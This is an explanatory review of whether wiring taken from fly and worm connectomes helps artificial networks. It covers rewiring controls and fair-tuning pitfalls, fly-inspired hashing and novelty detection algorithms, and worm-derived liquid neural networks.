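The simulated worm network had 82 sensory neurons, 140 motor neurons and 80 interneurons, which lie between the two. Brunton and colleagues set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and its sign from the sending neuron's transmitter. They did not train either one. The body was Janelia's virtual fly, which has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and body and 42 actuators that turn its leg joints.

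At each step, a random projection gave each of the worm's sensory neurons its own weighted sum of the sensor readings, regardless of what the neuron senses in a worm. A neuron that detects a chemical might therefore respond to the bend of a fly's knee. Activity then spread through the worm's wiring to the motor neurons. A trained network, the decoder, compressed the motor neurons' activity into 16 numbers and turned those into 42 commands for the legs. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the decoder, rewarding it when the legs followed the recorded movements of real flies.

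The sphinx walked very realistically, with joint angles and leg coordination like a real fly's. Activity in the worm's neurons rose and fell in time with the steps because the moving legs were driving the neurons through the sensors. In a model that paired a fly's brain with a fly's body, someone might have taken the same pattern for a brain producing the rhythm of walking.

Lifelike behaviour is therefore no evidence that a simulated brain is faithful when a trained component sits between the brain and the body. This applies to Eon's virtual fly, whose leg movements came from trained controllers. A realistic rhythm in the simulated neurons is not evidence either, because the body can impose that rhythm on them.

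Brunton and colleagues go further and assert that a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the decoder. They are probably right, but they don't report testing a random network, a fly's connectome, or a decoder that received the sensor readings directly. Their experiment shows that a worm's wiring was good enough for realistic walking, not that all wirings are equally good. Jin and colleagues trained rewired fly networks that learned to walk but kept to their heading less accurately than the network with the fly's own wiring.

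Minnick and colleagues, who trained nothing in their model of the brain and nerve cord, argue that fitting a model's parameters makes it impossible to ask how much the wiring alone explains. That is true of a single fitted model, but a modeller can fit several networks with different wiring in the same way and see which does best, provided the comparison is fair.

### The ladder of controls

Each control keeps some features of the real network and scrambles the rest, so a win for the real wiring means only that something in the scrambled part mattered. From weak to strong, the usual controls are:

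| Control | What it shares with the real network | What it rules out as the reason for a win |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | Number of neurons | Having a recurrent network at all |
| Random graph of matched density | Also the number of connections | Sparse wiring |
| Degree-preserving rewire | Also each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | Heavily connected hubs |
| Shared initialisation | Starting values that suit neither network in particular | A head start from values trained on the real wiring |
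| Rewire that keeps two-way connections and communities | Also the share of two-way connections, and how many connections run within and between groups of neurons | Two-way connections or grouping |

Shared initialisation affects training, not the graph, so researchers can combine it with any of the other controls. To preserve communities, they swap the targets of two connections only if both run from the same group of neurons to the same other group.

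Early studies of fly reservoirs used weak controls. Morra (2022), in *Imposing Connectome-Derived Topology on an Echo State Network*, replaced the random core of an echo state network, a common type of reservoir, with fly wiring and used it to predict chaotic time series. In four sets of trials, the fly network either made smaller errors than a standard random network or merely varied less from one version to the next. Morra and Flynn (2023), in *Multifunctionality in a Connectome-Based Reservoir Computer*, used wiring from the lateral horn, a region of the fly brain that processes smells. They found it was better than a random graph at performing mutually exclusive tasks without any change to its connections. It also worked across a wider range of settings, including some at which the random network became chaotic. Either advantage could come from the fly wiring's hubs, which are neurons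 with unusually many connections.

Cho and colleagues note that the wider evidence is mixed. In a 2021 comparison by Pircher and colleagues, random structures performed about as well as biological ones. A 2025 paper by Morra and others revisited time-series prediction and multifunctional networks under a range of settings, so its results are less likely to depend on one lucky choice.

In *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function*, McAllister and colleagues compared the fly's wiring with random networks of the same density. The fly's wiring did not generally achieve better raw performance, but it was more robust and efficient, and it also coped better with changed parameters. This robustness could be useful because sparse networks usually need careful tuning, but the comparison does not show whether it comes from hubs or from something more specific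 to the fly. Using less connection strength, like having short wiring, matters more to an animal than to ordinary software.

A degree-preserving rewire preserves hubs, but it can change other things that affect the result. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated foraging animals, some with a compressed fly connectome and others with rewired versions of it. In the fly, only 0.012% of the output from the smell receptors goes directly to the descending neurons that control movement. Rewiring raised this to about 10.6%, which gave the animals a direct route from smelling food to moving towards it. After 550 generations, the rewired animals were ahead.

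Park then rewired only the interior of the network, keeping every connection that left a sensory neuron or entered a descending one. The difference between the fly's wiring and these controls fell within the range that Park had set in advance as too small to matter. Adding shortcuts to the fly's own wiring raised its average fitness from 2.37 to 2.93, and fitness rose more when more shortcuts were added. Rewiring the same kinds of connection without creating shortcuts made no difference. So the earlier control had beaten the connectome because of shortcuts that the rewiring had introduced by accident. The same kind of accident could make a connectome look good on a task where shortcuts do harm.

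### Values that suit one wiring

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, made several of these comparisons in turn, using Lappalainen and colleagues' model of fly vision. The networks had to report the direction of a moving edge in 12 short clips. Dhiman first started the fly network and a random graph of the same density from values that earlier training had fitted to the fly's wiring. He then gave both networks the same fresh starting values, and finally replaced the random graph with a degree-preserving rewire. The table shows how much larger the control's error was than the fly network's.

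| Starting values | Control | After 5 training steps | After 10 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on the fly's wiring | Random graph | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Fresh | Random graph | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Fresh | Degree-preserving rewire | 0.0003 | −0.002 |

The fly network's lead disappeared once the starting values were fair. The fly network had also been much less active than the random graph, which might have meant it used less energy. Most of that difference disappeared with the fair starting values too, and the degree-preserving rewired networks were slightly less active than the fly network.

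This is good evidence that the original lead came from the inherited values. It is much weaker evidence that the fly's wiring doesn't help, because the networks had hardly begun to learn. Lappalainen and colleagues trained theirs for about 250,000 rounds, and Dhiman stopped at ten. With fresh values, the fly network's error after five steps was 0.5155 and the rewires' was 0.5172. The target is the cosine and sine of the direction. If the error is an average over both, as it usually is, a network that always output zero would score 0.5. By that measure, neither the fly network nor the rewires had learned anything yet, so their errors would be similar whether or not the wiring helps.

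The rewires were also mild. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a network of 1.5 million connections, and each swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds of the fly's wiring stayed in place. Cho and colleagues left only 0.6% of the wiring in place. Dhiman's random graph did scramble the wiring thoroughly, so the loss of the fly's lead doesn't depend on the mild rewires, but the near-identical scores of those rewires add little evidence.

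Comparing two networks by giving one the other's trained values can mislead even when the two are equally good. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Yeyuan Liu rotated the visual model's wiring by 180 degrees, so that a connection to the column above became a connection to the column below. The rotated network can do for an upside-down film what the original does for an upright one, and Liu calculated that its error on the ordinary films could come within about 0.07 of the original's. But when it inherited the original's trained values, its error was 32% higher than the original's, while a version with its spatial pattern destroyed was only 7% worse. The rotated network ranked lower because the inherited decoder was still fitted to the original arrangement. After 20,000 rounds of further training, the rotated network's error was still higher, at 5.60 compared with 5.47 for the version without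 the spatial pattern.

A modeller can introduce the same bias without any training, by choosing settings that make the real wiring work. Suppose the two wirings are equally good overall and there are four possible settings:

| Setting | Fly's wiring | Rewire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If a modeller keeps only the settings at which the fly's wiring scores at least 0.8, the first two settings remain. The fly's wiring then averages 0.9 and the rewired network 0.7, although neither is better overall. Liu measured this effect by labelling one shuffled network "real" and comparing it with others shuffled in the same way. In a model of the fly's compass, the false advantage was as large as 0.18. The actual fly wiring had appeared to beat that kind of shuffle by 0.42, so a large part of its lead may have come from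 the choice of settings.

Tuning each wiring separately solves this problem, and some advantages remain. Liu tried 400 combinations of settings for the compass. The fly's wiring kept a stable record of heading in the dark in 42% of them, and fully rewired versions did so in none. At their own best settings, the fly's wiring scored 0.88 for memory and the fully rewired versions scored less than 0.29. A model of the mushroom body also learned better when its pathways for reward and punishment were kept separate, however Liu tuned it.

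In another result from the mushroom body, the fly's wiring from the Kenyon cells to the output neurons gave accuracy 0.09 higher than shuffled wiring when Liu tuned each separately, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only settings consistent with what experimenters know about which Kenyon cells are most easily excited. At the mix of active cells estimated from recordings, the model with the fly's wiring barely learned, so something in the model must be wrong. A neuroscientist should therefore distrust the higher accuracy, but separate tuning is the right test for an engineer, who doesn't need settings that a living fly could have.

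### Why the studies disagree

The positive and negative results conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions.

| Study | What training or tuning could change | Strongest control | Result for the fly's wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllister and colleagues | Readout | Random graph of matched density | About equal, but more robust |
| Dhiman | 734 shared values and the decoder | Degree-preserving rewire, fresh start | Equal after ten steps |
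| Park | Strengths, cell properties and readouts, with connections added or removed | Rewire that keeps sensory and motor connections | About equal |
| Liu, compass | Six settings for the whole circuit | Rewires tuned separately | Clear win |
| Jin and colleagues | Encoder, decoder, update rule and descriptors | Degree-preserving rewire | Win |
| Cho and colleagues | Every connection strength | Degree-preserving rewire | Win |

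The task explains some of the difference. A compass needs a ring of neurons with the right neighbours, and few rearrangements of the wiring produce one. Many reservoir tasks need only a network that mixes its inputs richly, and a random network does that too. But a match between the task and the circuit can't explain why the fly's wiring helped with addition. It is more likely that the wiring helped because of some general feature that rewiring removes, such as its many two-way connections.

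The results also depend on what the researchers trained. With only six settings to adjust, the compass model's behaviour has to come mostly from its wiring. Training can make up for poor wiring once a modeller can adjust each neuron. Liu cites a study in which shuffled compass wiring could hold a heading, though not on a ring, after researchers trained a separate gain for every neuron. In the sphinx, the decoder could make up for having a different animal's nervous system.

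*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how many neurons a simulation can do without, but it also provides a useful contrast with models that have trained decoders. The team examined a published 148-neuron circuit for walking, cut down from a simulation of the fly's nerve cord. Removing any one of its three interneurons stopped the circuit from working, and the matching neuron from the other side of the body could not replace it. Particular neurons are indispensable there because no trained decoder compensates for their loss. The result may not hold in a real fly, and it doesn't show that the circuit would help a robot.

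Cho and colleagues' result is the hardest to explain away. They trained every connection strength, so the rewired networks could adjust as freely as the fly network. All the networks started from random values, so inherited connection strengths can't have helped the fly network. Their rewiring was also far more thorough than Dhiman's, and the networks trained long enough to learn.

However, they used the same training settings for every network. They chose these while developing the method and didn't retune them for the rewires. In the language task, scores from three runs with the fly's wiring had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, while two of the rewires had standard deviations of 8.9 and 11.2. Such large variation between runs suggests that the rewires might do better with a different learning rate or rate of forgetting. The addition task doesn't suggest this, because the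 fly's wiring gave the more variable results there. Tuning could therefore explain some of the gap in the language task, but it would need to have a large effect to close all 17 points.

### An experiment that could settle it

The most informative experiment would repeat Cho and colleagues' tasks with better controls. It would compare the fly's wiring with plain degree-preserving rewires and with rewires that keep the two-way connections, the communities, or both. Because of Park's result, some rewires should also keep the routes from the senses to the output. Each kind would need many examples. The fly's wiring beat all 20 rewires in the language task, but a network no different from the others would come first by chance one time in 21.

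The researchers would train every network from fresh values until it stopped improving, and spend the same effort finding good settings for each kind of wiring. They would also repeat the whole comparison with one rewired network treated as the "real" one. Any advantage it showed would measure the bias in the method. Adding an ordinary network, tuned as carefully and given the same computing power, would show whether the biological wiring is useful in engineering.

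If the fly's wiring lost its lead once every network had its own settings, the earlier results would be due to the training. If it still beat plain rewires but only tied with those that keep the two-way connections, those connections would be a candidate for a usable principle. If it beat all the rewires, the wiring would contain something useful that nobody has yet identified. In any of these cases, AI developers would have little reason to adopt the fly's wiring for these tasks if it lost to the ordinary network.

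Nobody has run a comparison like this for the vision model either. Liu tried to prepare one by training the fly's own wiring from scratch for 250,000 rounds, but the resulting network's error, 5.59, was worse than most of the original networks', so the procedure wasn't good enough to judge rewired versions. The sphinx would be easier to test. Brunton and colleagues have released their code, so someone could replace the worm's connectome with a random network, or bypass it, and see whether the fly still walks.

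## Algorithms taken from the fly's sense of smell

Researchers can work out what a circuit in a fly's brain computes and write that down as an algorithm, without copying the wiring connection by connection. The clearest example is *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017), which described how a fly labels odours and turned the description into a method for searching databases.

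### How a fly labels a smell

A fly has about 50 types of smell receptor, each sensitive to a different range of odours. Neurons with the same type of receptor connect to one small structure, a glomerulus, so the brain first receives an odour as a list of about 50 activity levels. The next neurons scale these levels so that their average is nearly the same for every odour at every concentration. Without this scaling, the fly might mistake a stronger whiff of the same odour for a different odour.

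The signal then spreads to about 2,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, each of which adds up the activity of about six of the 50 channels. The Kenyon cells all excite a single inhibitory neuron, called APL, which inhibits all of them. Only about 100 cells, the most strongly driven 5%, keep firing. Dasgupta and colleagues call this set of cells the odour's tag.

Two unrelated odours that each activate 100 of the 2,000 cells would share about 5 cells by chance (100 × 100 / 2,000), so a fly can learn to avoid one without avoiding the other. Similar odours share many more cells, so what the fly learns about one carries over to the other.

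### The hashing algorithm

A hash function turns an item into a short code. In locality-sensitive hashing, similar items are more likely than dissimilar ones to get the same or similar codes. A search program can look for similar images by comparing their codes, which is much faster than comparing the images. The standard method takes the *d* numbers that describe an item, multiplies each by its own random number drawn from a bell curve, and adds up the results. Doing this *k* times with new random numbers gives a code of *k* numbers.

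*Neural Neighborhood Encoding for Classification* (2020) writes the fly's version compactly as

h(x) = Γ(M x)

Here x is the list of inputs, and M is a table of zeros and ones with one row for each simulated Kenyon cell. The ones in each row, which are placed at random and never trained, mark the few inputs that the cell adds up. Γ is the winner-take-all step, which sets the *k* largest totals to 1 and all the others to 0.

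A small example has five inputs and eight cells, each of which adds up two of the inputs. The three cells with the highest totals win. Odour A is (9, 6, 1, 3, 2), the similar odour B is (7, 8, 1, 4, 1), and the very different odour C is (1, 2, 8, 3, 7). Each odour's inputs add up to 21, as if already scaled to the same total. The winning cells' totals are in bold.

| Cell | Inputs it adds | A | B | C |
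|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | **15** | **15** | 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | **10** | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 9 | **12** | 5 |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | 3 | 2 | **15** |
| 5 | 4 and 5 | 5 | 5 | **10** |
| 6 | 1 and 4 | **12** | **11** | 4 |
| 7 | 2 and 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 3 and 4 | 4 | 5 | **11** |

A's tag is cells 1, 2 and 6, and B's is cells 1, 3 and 6, so the two similar odours share two cells out of three. C's tag is cells 4, 5 and 8, so it shares no cells with A or B.

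### Results against standard hashing

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on 10,000 items from each of three standard datasets, two of images and one of words. For 1,000 queries, they measured how well each method recovered the 200 items closest to the query. The score, mean average precision, rises when a method finds more of these items and ranks them nearer the top.

Replacing the numbers drawn from a bell curve with mostly zeros and a few ones barely affected accuracy and cut the computation by a factor of 20. The improvement in accuracy came mainly from the winner-take-all step. On one image set, tags made from the four most active cells scored 32.4%, compared with 17.7% for tags made from four cells chosen at random in advance. In a larger network with ten cells for every input, the fly algorithm scored 44.8% on handwritten digits with four-cell tags, while standard hashing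 scored 16.0%.

The two methods used the same amount of arithmetic in the first comparison but not in the second. A digit image has 784 pixels, so computing a standard code of four numbers takes about 6,300 operations. The larger fly network has 7,840 cells that each add up about 78 pixels, which takes roughly 615,000 operations in total.

Senge (2026) repeated the experiment in *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm* and found much the same pattern. With tags of four cells, the fly algorithm scored 3.1 times as high as standard hashing on the digits. Its advantage shrank as tags grew longer, and on odours and words standard hashing overtook it at around 8 to 16 active cells. When Senge gave standard hashing as much arithmetic as the larger fly network uses, it did better on every dataset.

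That extra arithmetic produces a much longer code, which takes more space to store and more time to compare, so Senge also tried standard codes made of single bits. The table gives scores for finding similar odour mixtures with a network that has the wiring of a real fly's mushroom body.

| Code | Score |
|---|---|
| Fly algorithm, 92 active cells | 0.406 |
| Standard, 92 bits | 0.296 |
| Standard, same arithmetic as the fly (102 bits) | 0.305 |
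| Standard, same storage as the fly (523 bits) | 0.454 |

Whether the fly algorithm beats its baseline depends on which resource an engineer needs to save. Its advantage is clearest when resource use depends on how many units are active. Senge suggests this may be true of neuromorphic chips, though he didn't test one.

### Recognising something new

A fly also needs to notice unfamiliar smells. One output neuron of the mushroom body, MBON-α′3, responds strongly to a new odour and less each time the odour returns. Hattori and colleagues reported this in 2017 and proposed that each exposure weakens the synapses from the Kenyon cells that the odour activates. According to the Salk Institute's *To detect new odors, fruit fly brains improve on a well-known computer* (2018), Navlakha read their study and noticed that the circuit resembled a Bloom filter.

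A Bloom filter, a data structure from the 1970s, records which items a program has seen without storing the items themselves. In one form, it starts as a row of ones. Each item hashes to a few positions in the row, and the program sets these to zero. If an item arrives and all its positions are already zero, the program has probably seen it before.

Dasgupta, Sheehan and colleagues (2018), in *A neural data structure for novelty detection*, treated the synapses from the Kenyon cells to MBON-α′3 as such a row. Each synapse starts with a weight w of 1. When an odour arrives, the weights change as follows:

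- for active cells, w becomes w × δ, with δ between 0 and 1;
- for inactive cells, w becomes w + ε, with ε small.

An odour's novelty is the average weight of its active cells. In the small example above, if δ and ε are both zero, the weights of cells 1, 2 and 6 drop to zero when the fly smells A. A then has a novelty of 0, C has 1, and B has 1/3, because cell 3 is the only one of B's active cells that still has its full weight. An ordinary Bloom filter gives only a yes or no, and it treats a near-copy of a stored item as new. If ε is above zero, a smell also gradually becomes novel again as the fly smells others.

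The model fitted recordings from real flies. The more Kenyon cells two odours shared in the model, the less MBON-α′3 responded to the second (r = −0.94). But the recordings covered few pairs of odours, and simply comparing the receptors' responses to the two odours predicted the neuron's activity almost as well (r = 0.91).

The researchers also compared the fly's filter with an ordinary Bloom filter and an earlier distance-sensitive one on five datasets, and report that theirs outperformed previous filters. They scored each filter by how closely its output tracked an item's distance from the nearest stored item. A filter that outputs only yes or no is bound to score poorly on that measure, so the distance-sensitive filter is the fairer baseline. Senge later tested a simplified version on a different task, distinguishing familiar odour mixtures from new ones. It scored 0.56, where guessing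 scores 0.5.

*A neural theory for counting memories* extends the approach from detecting whether something is new to estimating how often it has appeared. The proposed circuit corresponds to a count sketch, which computer scientists already used to count events in data streams.

### Versions that learn

The original algorithm leaves its connections random. Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues (2020), in *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search*, trained them and called the result BioHash. In its simplest form, each training image x changes only the connections W of the cell that responds most strongly:

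W ← W + η (x − (W·x) W)

W·x is the cell's response, and η is a small learning rate. The rule moves the winning cell's weights towards the image, so the cells' weights end up concentrated where images are common. Ryali and colleagues point out that this simple form is a version of spherical k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters. An image's tag then lists the cluster centres closest to it.

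They measured whether the retrieved images belonged to the same class as the query, so their scores aren't comparable with those from 2017. The table shows scores as percentages for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with codes of length 4 and 32.

| Method | Learns from data | Digits, 4 | Digits, 32 | Photographs, 4 | Photographs, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hashing | No | 13.8 | 26.2 | 12.5 | 18.1 |
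| Original fly algorithm | No | 20.0 | 32.3 | 16.5 | 21.4 |
| Iterative quantization | Yes | 28.5 | 43.6 | 14.5 | 20.6 |
| BioHash without winner-take-all | Yes | 29.8 | 36.5 | 12.4 | 17.8 |
| BioHash | Yes | 49.3 | 55.5 | 21.6 | 24.0 |

Iterative quantization, which is not based on the fly brain, beat the original fly algorithm on the images of digits but not on the photographs. BioHash beat both algorithms. The version of BioHash without winner-take-all uses the same learning rule, but it has only one cell per bit of the code and keeps only the sign of each cell's response. Its lower scores are good evidence that picking a few winners from many cells helps.

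BioHash's lead is smaller when the codes take up equal space, because recording which cells won takes more than one bit per winner. On the digits, a BioHash tag with two winners, which takes 12 bits, scored 44.4%. With 16 bits, iterative quantization scored 41.2%, and the best deep-learning method that Ryali and colleagues compared scored 45.4%. BioHash without winner-take-all scored 31.7% with 16 bits, so storage alone can't explain the benefit of picking winners.

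BioHash also differs from the fly in how many cells it uses relative to its input. The fly spreads 50 channels over 2,000 cells. For the digits, Ryali and colleagues kept 5% of BioHash's cells active, so even their longest tag, with 32 active cells, needed only 640 cells, fewer than the input's 784 pixels. BioHash still did well on the digits without expanding its input as the fly does.

Liang, Ryali and colleagues (2021), in *Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?*, dropped the expansion. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that have similar meanings. The researchers fed a network snippets of text, typically 11 words long, through 40,000 inputs, with 20,000 for the middle word and 20,000 for the words around it. Only 400 Kenyon cells received these inputs, and their connections learned which words tend to occur together.

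On six tests of word similarity, the network scored below two established methods, GloVe and word2vec, though it came close to GloVe on some. It did better than GloVe at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences (57.7% against 54.9%), but worse than the language model BERT (61.2%). It sorted messages by topic about as well as BERT, but was much less accurate at judging whether film reviews were favourable (77.1% against 90.8%).

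Liang and colleagues present faster training as the main advantage, but the evidence is mixed. BERT had trained on about 40 times as much text as the fly network. GloVe, trained on the same text as the fly network, took about 10 hours on 16 processor threads. The fly network took 25 to 76 minutes on 44 processor cores for each pass through the text, and two or three passes gave accurate results. That is roughly 37 to 167 core-hours, against 160 thread-hours for GloVe, so on ordinary processors the fly network could have needed about a quarter of GloVe's processor time or about the same amount.

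In the same experiments, Liang and colleagues also used the original fly algorithm to compress finished GloVe embeddings. It beat standard one-bit hashing on all six similarity tests at every code length they tried. With 64 winners, it also beat their trained fly network on five of the six, though the embeddings it compressed already captured what the words meant.

Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha applied a design based on the fly's mushroom body to continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. They reported that the design reduced this forgetting. The small overlap between tags may explain the result. If learning changes only the output connections of active cells, and two unrelated items share about 5% of those cells, learning about one item leaves most of the connections used for the other unchanged. Similar items share more cells,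 so they would still interfere with each other. The idea can also be reached without studying the fly. Bricken and colleagues argued in 2023 that sparse distributed memory, an older model of memory devised by Pentti Kanerva, is also good at continual learning.

### Use outside neuroscience

A few engineers and biologists have used the hashing algorithm. *A Drosophila-inspired intelligent olfactory biomimetic sensing system for gas recognition* describes an electronic nose that spreads 16 inputs over 640 units and keeps the top 32, copying the fly's 40-fold expansion and the 5% of cells that stay active. *Using DenseFly algorithm for cell searching on massive scRNA-seq datasets* tests the fly algorithm and a later variant, DenseFly, as ways to find similar cells in large gene-activity datasets. DenseFly comes from Sharma and Navlakha's *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive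 Hashing* (2018).

Interest in the method has continued. *On Design Choices in Similarity-Preserving Sparse Randomized Embeddings* (2025) cites work on the fly alongside Kanerva's memory model, and Senge's replication followed in October 2026. These small-scale uses and academic studies show that the algorithm has spread beyond neuroscience, but not that it matters to the companies building the most capable AI.

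### Where the algorithm came from

The hashing algorithm is closer to a usable principle than anything engineers have taken from a fly's exact wiring. The Salk Institute (2017) quotes Stevens as calling the work a "proof of principle" that researchers could learn enough about the brain's methods to improve machine computation. But the knowledge behind it came from ordinary neuroscience, not from a connectome or a simulated brain. In 2013 Caron and colleagues had traced the inputs of individual Kenyon cells and concluded that each cell's set of inputs was effectively random. Recordings had shown that few Kenyon cells respond to any one odour, and other experiments had linked this to inhibition from APL.

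*Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*, published in 2014, already described the 50 glomeruli, the 2,000 Kenyon cells, their sparse activity and how their inputs vary between flies. FlyWire appeared seven years after the hashing algorithm. The first complete map of a mushroom body, a larva's, came out the same year as the algorithm, but Dasgupta and colleagues didn't use it.

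Neuroscience contributed something to computing here, though computer scientists already had parts of the method. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that random projections were common and that earlier hashing methods used steps like winner-take-all. But they knew of no earlier method that used sparse projections of zeros and ones, and they credit the fly with the combination.

Researchers working from a connectome alone might have missed the algorithm's most useful step, in which only a few Kenyon cells fire. Far too many fired in Minnick and colleagues' simulation, and recordings from living flies were needed to show that so few should.

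### Testing the real wiring

Later maps showed that the inputs to Kenyon cells aren't entirely random. Senge cites a 2022 study by Zheng and colleagues, who found that Kenyon cells sample certain glomeruli together, including some that respond to food odours. In their simulations, the real wiring distinguished odours less well than random wiring did.

Senge tested whether this structure helps with similarity search. He replaced the hashing algorithm's random table with the wiring from glomeruli to Kenyon cells in four connectomes, which cover seven brain hemispheres. For comparison, he made degree-preserving rewires, which changed only the pairing of glomeruli with cells.

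Across 168 combinations of hemisphere, dataset and tag length, the real wiring scored a median of 1.6% lower than its rewired versions. It beat all of them in only two combinations and lost to all of them in 59. On odours, however, the difference nearly disappeared when Senge estimated the missing receptor responses instead of setting them to zero. It is therefore safer to conclude that the real pairing doesn't help than that it does harm. By contrast, Cho and colleagues found that a whole fly connectome beat its rewired versions on the addition and language tasks.

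The wiring is also uneven, with some glomeruli reaching far more Kenyon cells than others, and this did lower the scores. In one hemisphere, the glomerulus DC1 connects to 473 cells, while the average is about 195. When Senge rearranged the connections so that every glomerulus reached the same number of cells, without adding connections, scores rose in all seven hemispheres, by an average of 3.9% to 6.4%. The 2017 algorithm already had nearly even connections because it assigned them at random.

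The uneven pattern is much the same in all four flies, which suggests that it is useful to them, perhaps because it gives more cells to the smells that matter most for finding food. Senge's test can't show this, because it treats every connection as equally strong and scores only similarity search. But an engineer who wants to search a database should keep the random table from 2017 and doesn't need a connectome.

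## From worm circuits to liquid neural networks

Work on a worm's reflex led to Liquid AI, a company that makes language models, while fly hashing has found only small-scale uses. The company is named after liquid neural networks, which Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner and their colleagues developed after modelling parts of the *C. elegans* nervous system. People often cite these networks as an example of worm research contributing to AI. The earliest controllers used real worm wiring, but later versions kept less and less of it.

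### A touch reflex as a robot controller

When someone taps its dish, a worm backs away or moves forward. The tap-withdrawal circuit produces this reflex. Touch sensors towards the front of the body (AVM and ALM) and the rear (PVD and PLM) send signals to a few interneurons, including two command neurons. AVB drives the worm forward and AVA drives it backward, and the worm moves in the direction driven by the more active of the two.

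In *Worm-level Control through Search-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lechner, Grosu and Hasani (2017) used a simulation of this circuit to balance a pole on a moving cart. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) also used it to drive an underpowered car up a steep hill and to park a wheeled robot.

The researchers kept the circuit's wiring but connected its neurons to new inputs and outputs. In the pole task, PLM responded when the pole leaned one way and AVM when it leaned the other. An upright pole left both at −70 mV, and the furthest lean raised one of them to −20 mV, so half that lean raised it to −45 mV. The motor neurons for forward and backward crawling pushed the cart right and left, respectively.

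A program tuned the controller's synapse strengths and electrical properties by changing them at random, testing the controller, and keeping any change that improved it. It repeated this thousands of times. The researchers didn't try to recover the worm's own values. In the parking robot, the AVA neuron ended up controlling right turns, which is unrelated to its role in the worm.

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, tested whether the wiring itself helped. Their version of the circuit had 11 neurons and 28 synapses. They compared its scores (higher is better) with those of randomly wired circuits of the same size, and with those of an MLP and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) that had the same number of units. An LSTM is a standard recurrent network that uses trained gates to control what information it keeps.

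| Controller | Pole on cart | Car on hill | Simulated running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm circuit | 1,169 | 91.5 | 2,587 |
| Random circuits | 138 | 54.0 | 1,743 |
| MLP | 1,177 | 95.9 | 1,272 |
| LSTM | 629 | 97.5 | 1,589 |

The worm circuit clearly beat the random ones, though its lead on the pole task is smaller than it looks. Its score of 1,169 seems to leave out failed runs, while the random circuits' score includes them. With failures included, the worm circuit scores 866 in the same paper.

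The random circuits were also a fairly weak control. They matched the worm's circuit in size and density, but the researchers chose each synapse's type at random and didn't preserve each neuron's number of connections. Randomly rewiring the worm's circuit while keeping those numbers and the mix of synapse types would have been a better test of the wiring.

On the running robot task, random circuits beat both the MLP and the LSTM, so some of the worm circuit's advantage over ordinary networks probably came from its neuron model or its training. On the pole task, an MLP trained with standard reinforcement learning did slightly better than the worm circuit.

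### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

In 2020 Lechner, Hasani and others published *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The new networks have almost the same name as those in the 2018 papers, but they copy a general arrangement that the researchers saw in the worm rather than any particular worm circuit. In this arrangement, sensory neurons feed interneurons, which feed command neurons, which feed motor neurons.

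To build a network, the designer chooses the number of neurons in each layer and roughly how many connections each should make. A program then randomly chooses which neurons connect and whether each connection excites or inhibits, while ensuring that every neuron receives input. It also adds some connections among the command neurons so that activity can circulate among them. The design therefore takes the order of the layers, the sparse wiring and the loops from the worm, but not the individual connections.

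The researchers trained such a network to keep a car in its lane by imitating human steering. A convolutional network first reduced each camera image to 32 features. These fed 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron, which set the steering angle. Those 19 neurons had 253 synapses. The complete system had about 75,000 trainable values, according to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, so most of them were in the image-processing part, which was not based on the worm.

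Yuan (2020), writing for the AI news site Synced, reported that the network's steering errors were similar to those of conventional networks. Its main advantage was size, as the whole system was 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional network and the control part was 970 times sparser than an LSTM. The researchers also claimed that the network handled noisy images better and that its few neurons made its decisions easier to interpret.

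These comparisons changed the wiring and the neuron model together, so they don't show how much the worm-like layers helped. To find out, someone would have to test the same neurons with equally sparse wiring that lacks those layers.

### How a liquid neuron works

The neuron model in the steering network has had more influence than its wiring. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, describe each neuron by

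dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

Here x is the neuron's state, τ is its basic time constant and A is a fixed level. A small trained network computes f from the current input and the states of the neurons. Rearranging the equation makes it easier to interpret:

dx/dt = −x/τ + f (A − x)

The first term makes the state leak away, and the second pulls it towards A with a force that depends on f. The usual model of the worm's graded synapses has the same form, with E in place of A. In such a model, a strong input changes not only where the neuron's voltage is heading but also how quickly it gets there. The neuron's effective time constant is

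τ_eff = τ / (1 + τ f)

Suppose τ is 1 second, A is 1 and the neuron starts at x = 0.2. Hasani and colleagues calculate the state a short time Δt later as

x_new = (x + Δt f A) / (1 + Δt (1/τ + f))

With Δt = 0.1 seconds, and with f held constant during the step, a weak and a strong input give:

| | Weak input, f = 0.25 | Strong input, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective time constant | 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 s | 1 / 5 = 0.2 s |
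| Level at which x settles | 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 | 4 / 5 = 0.8 |
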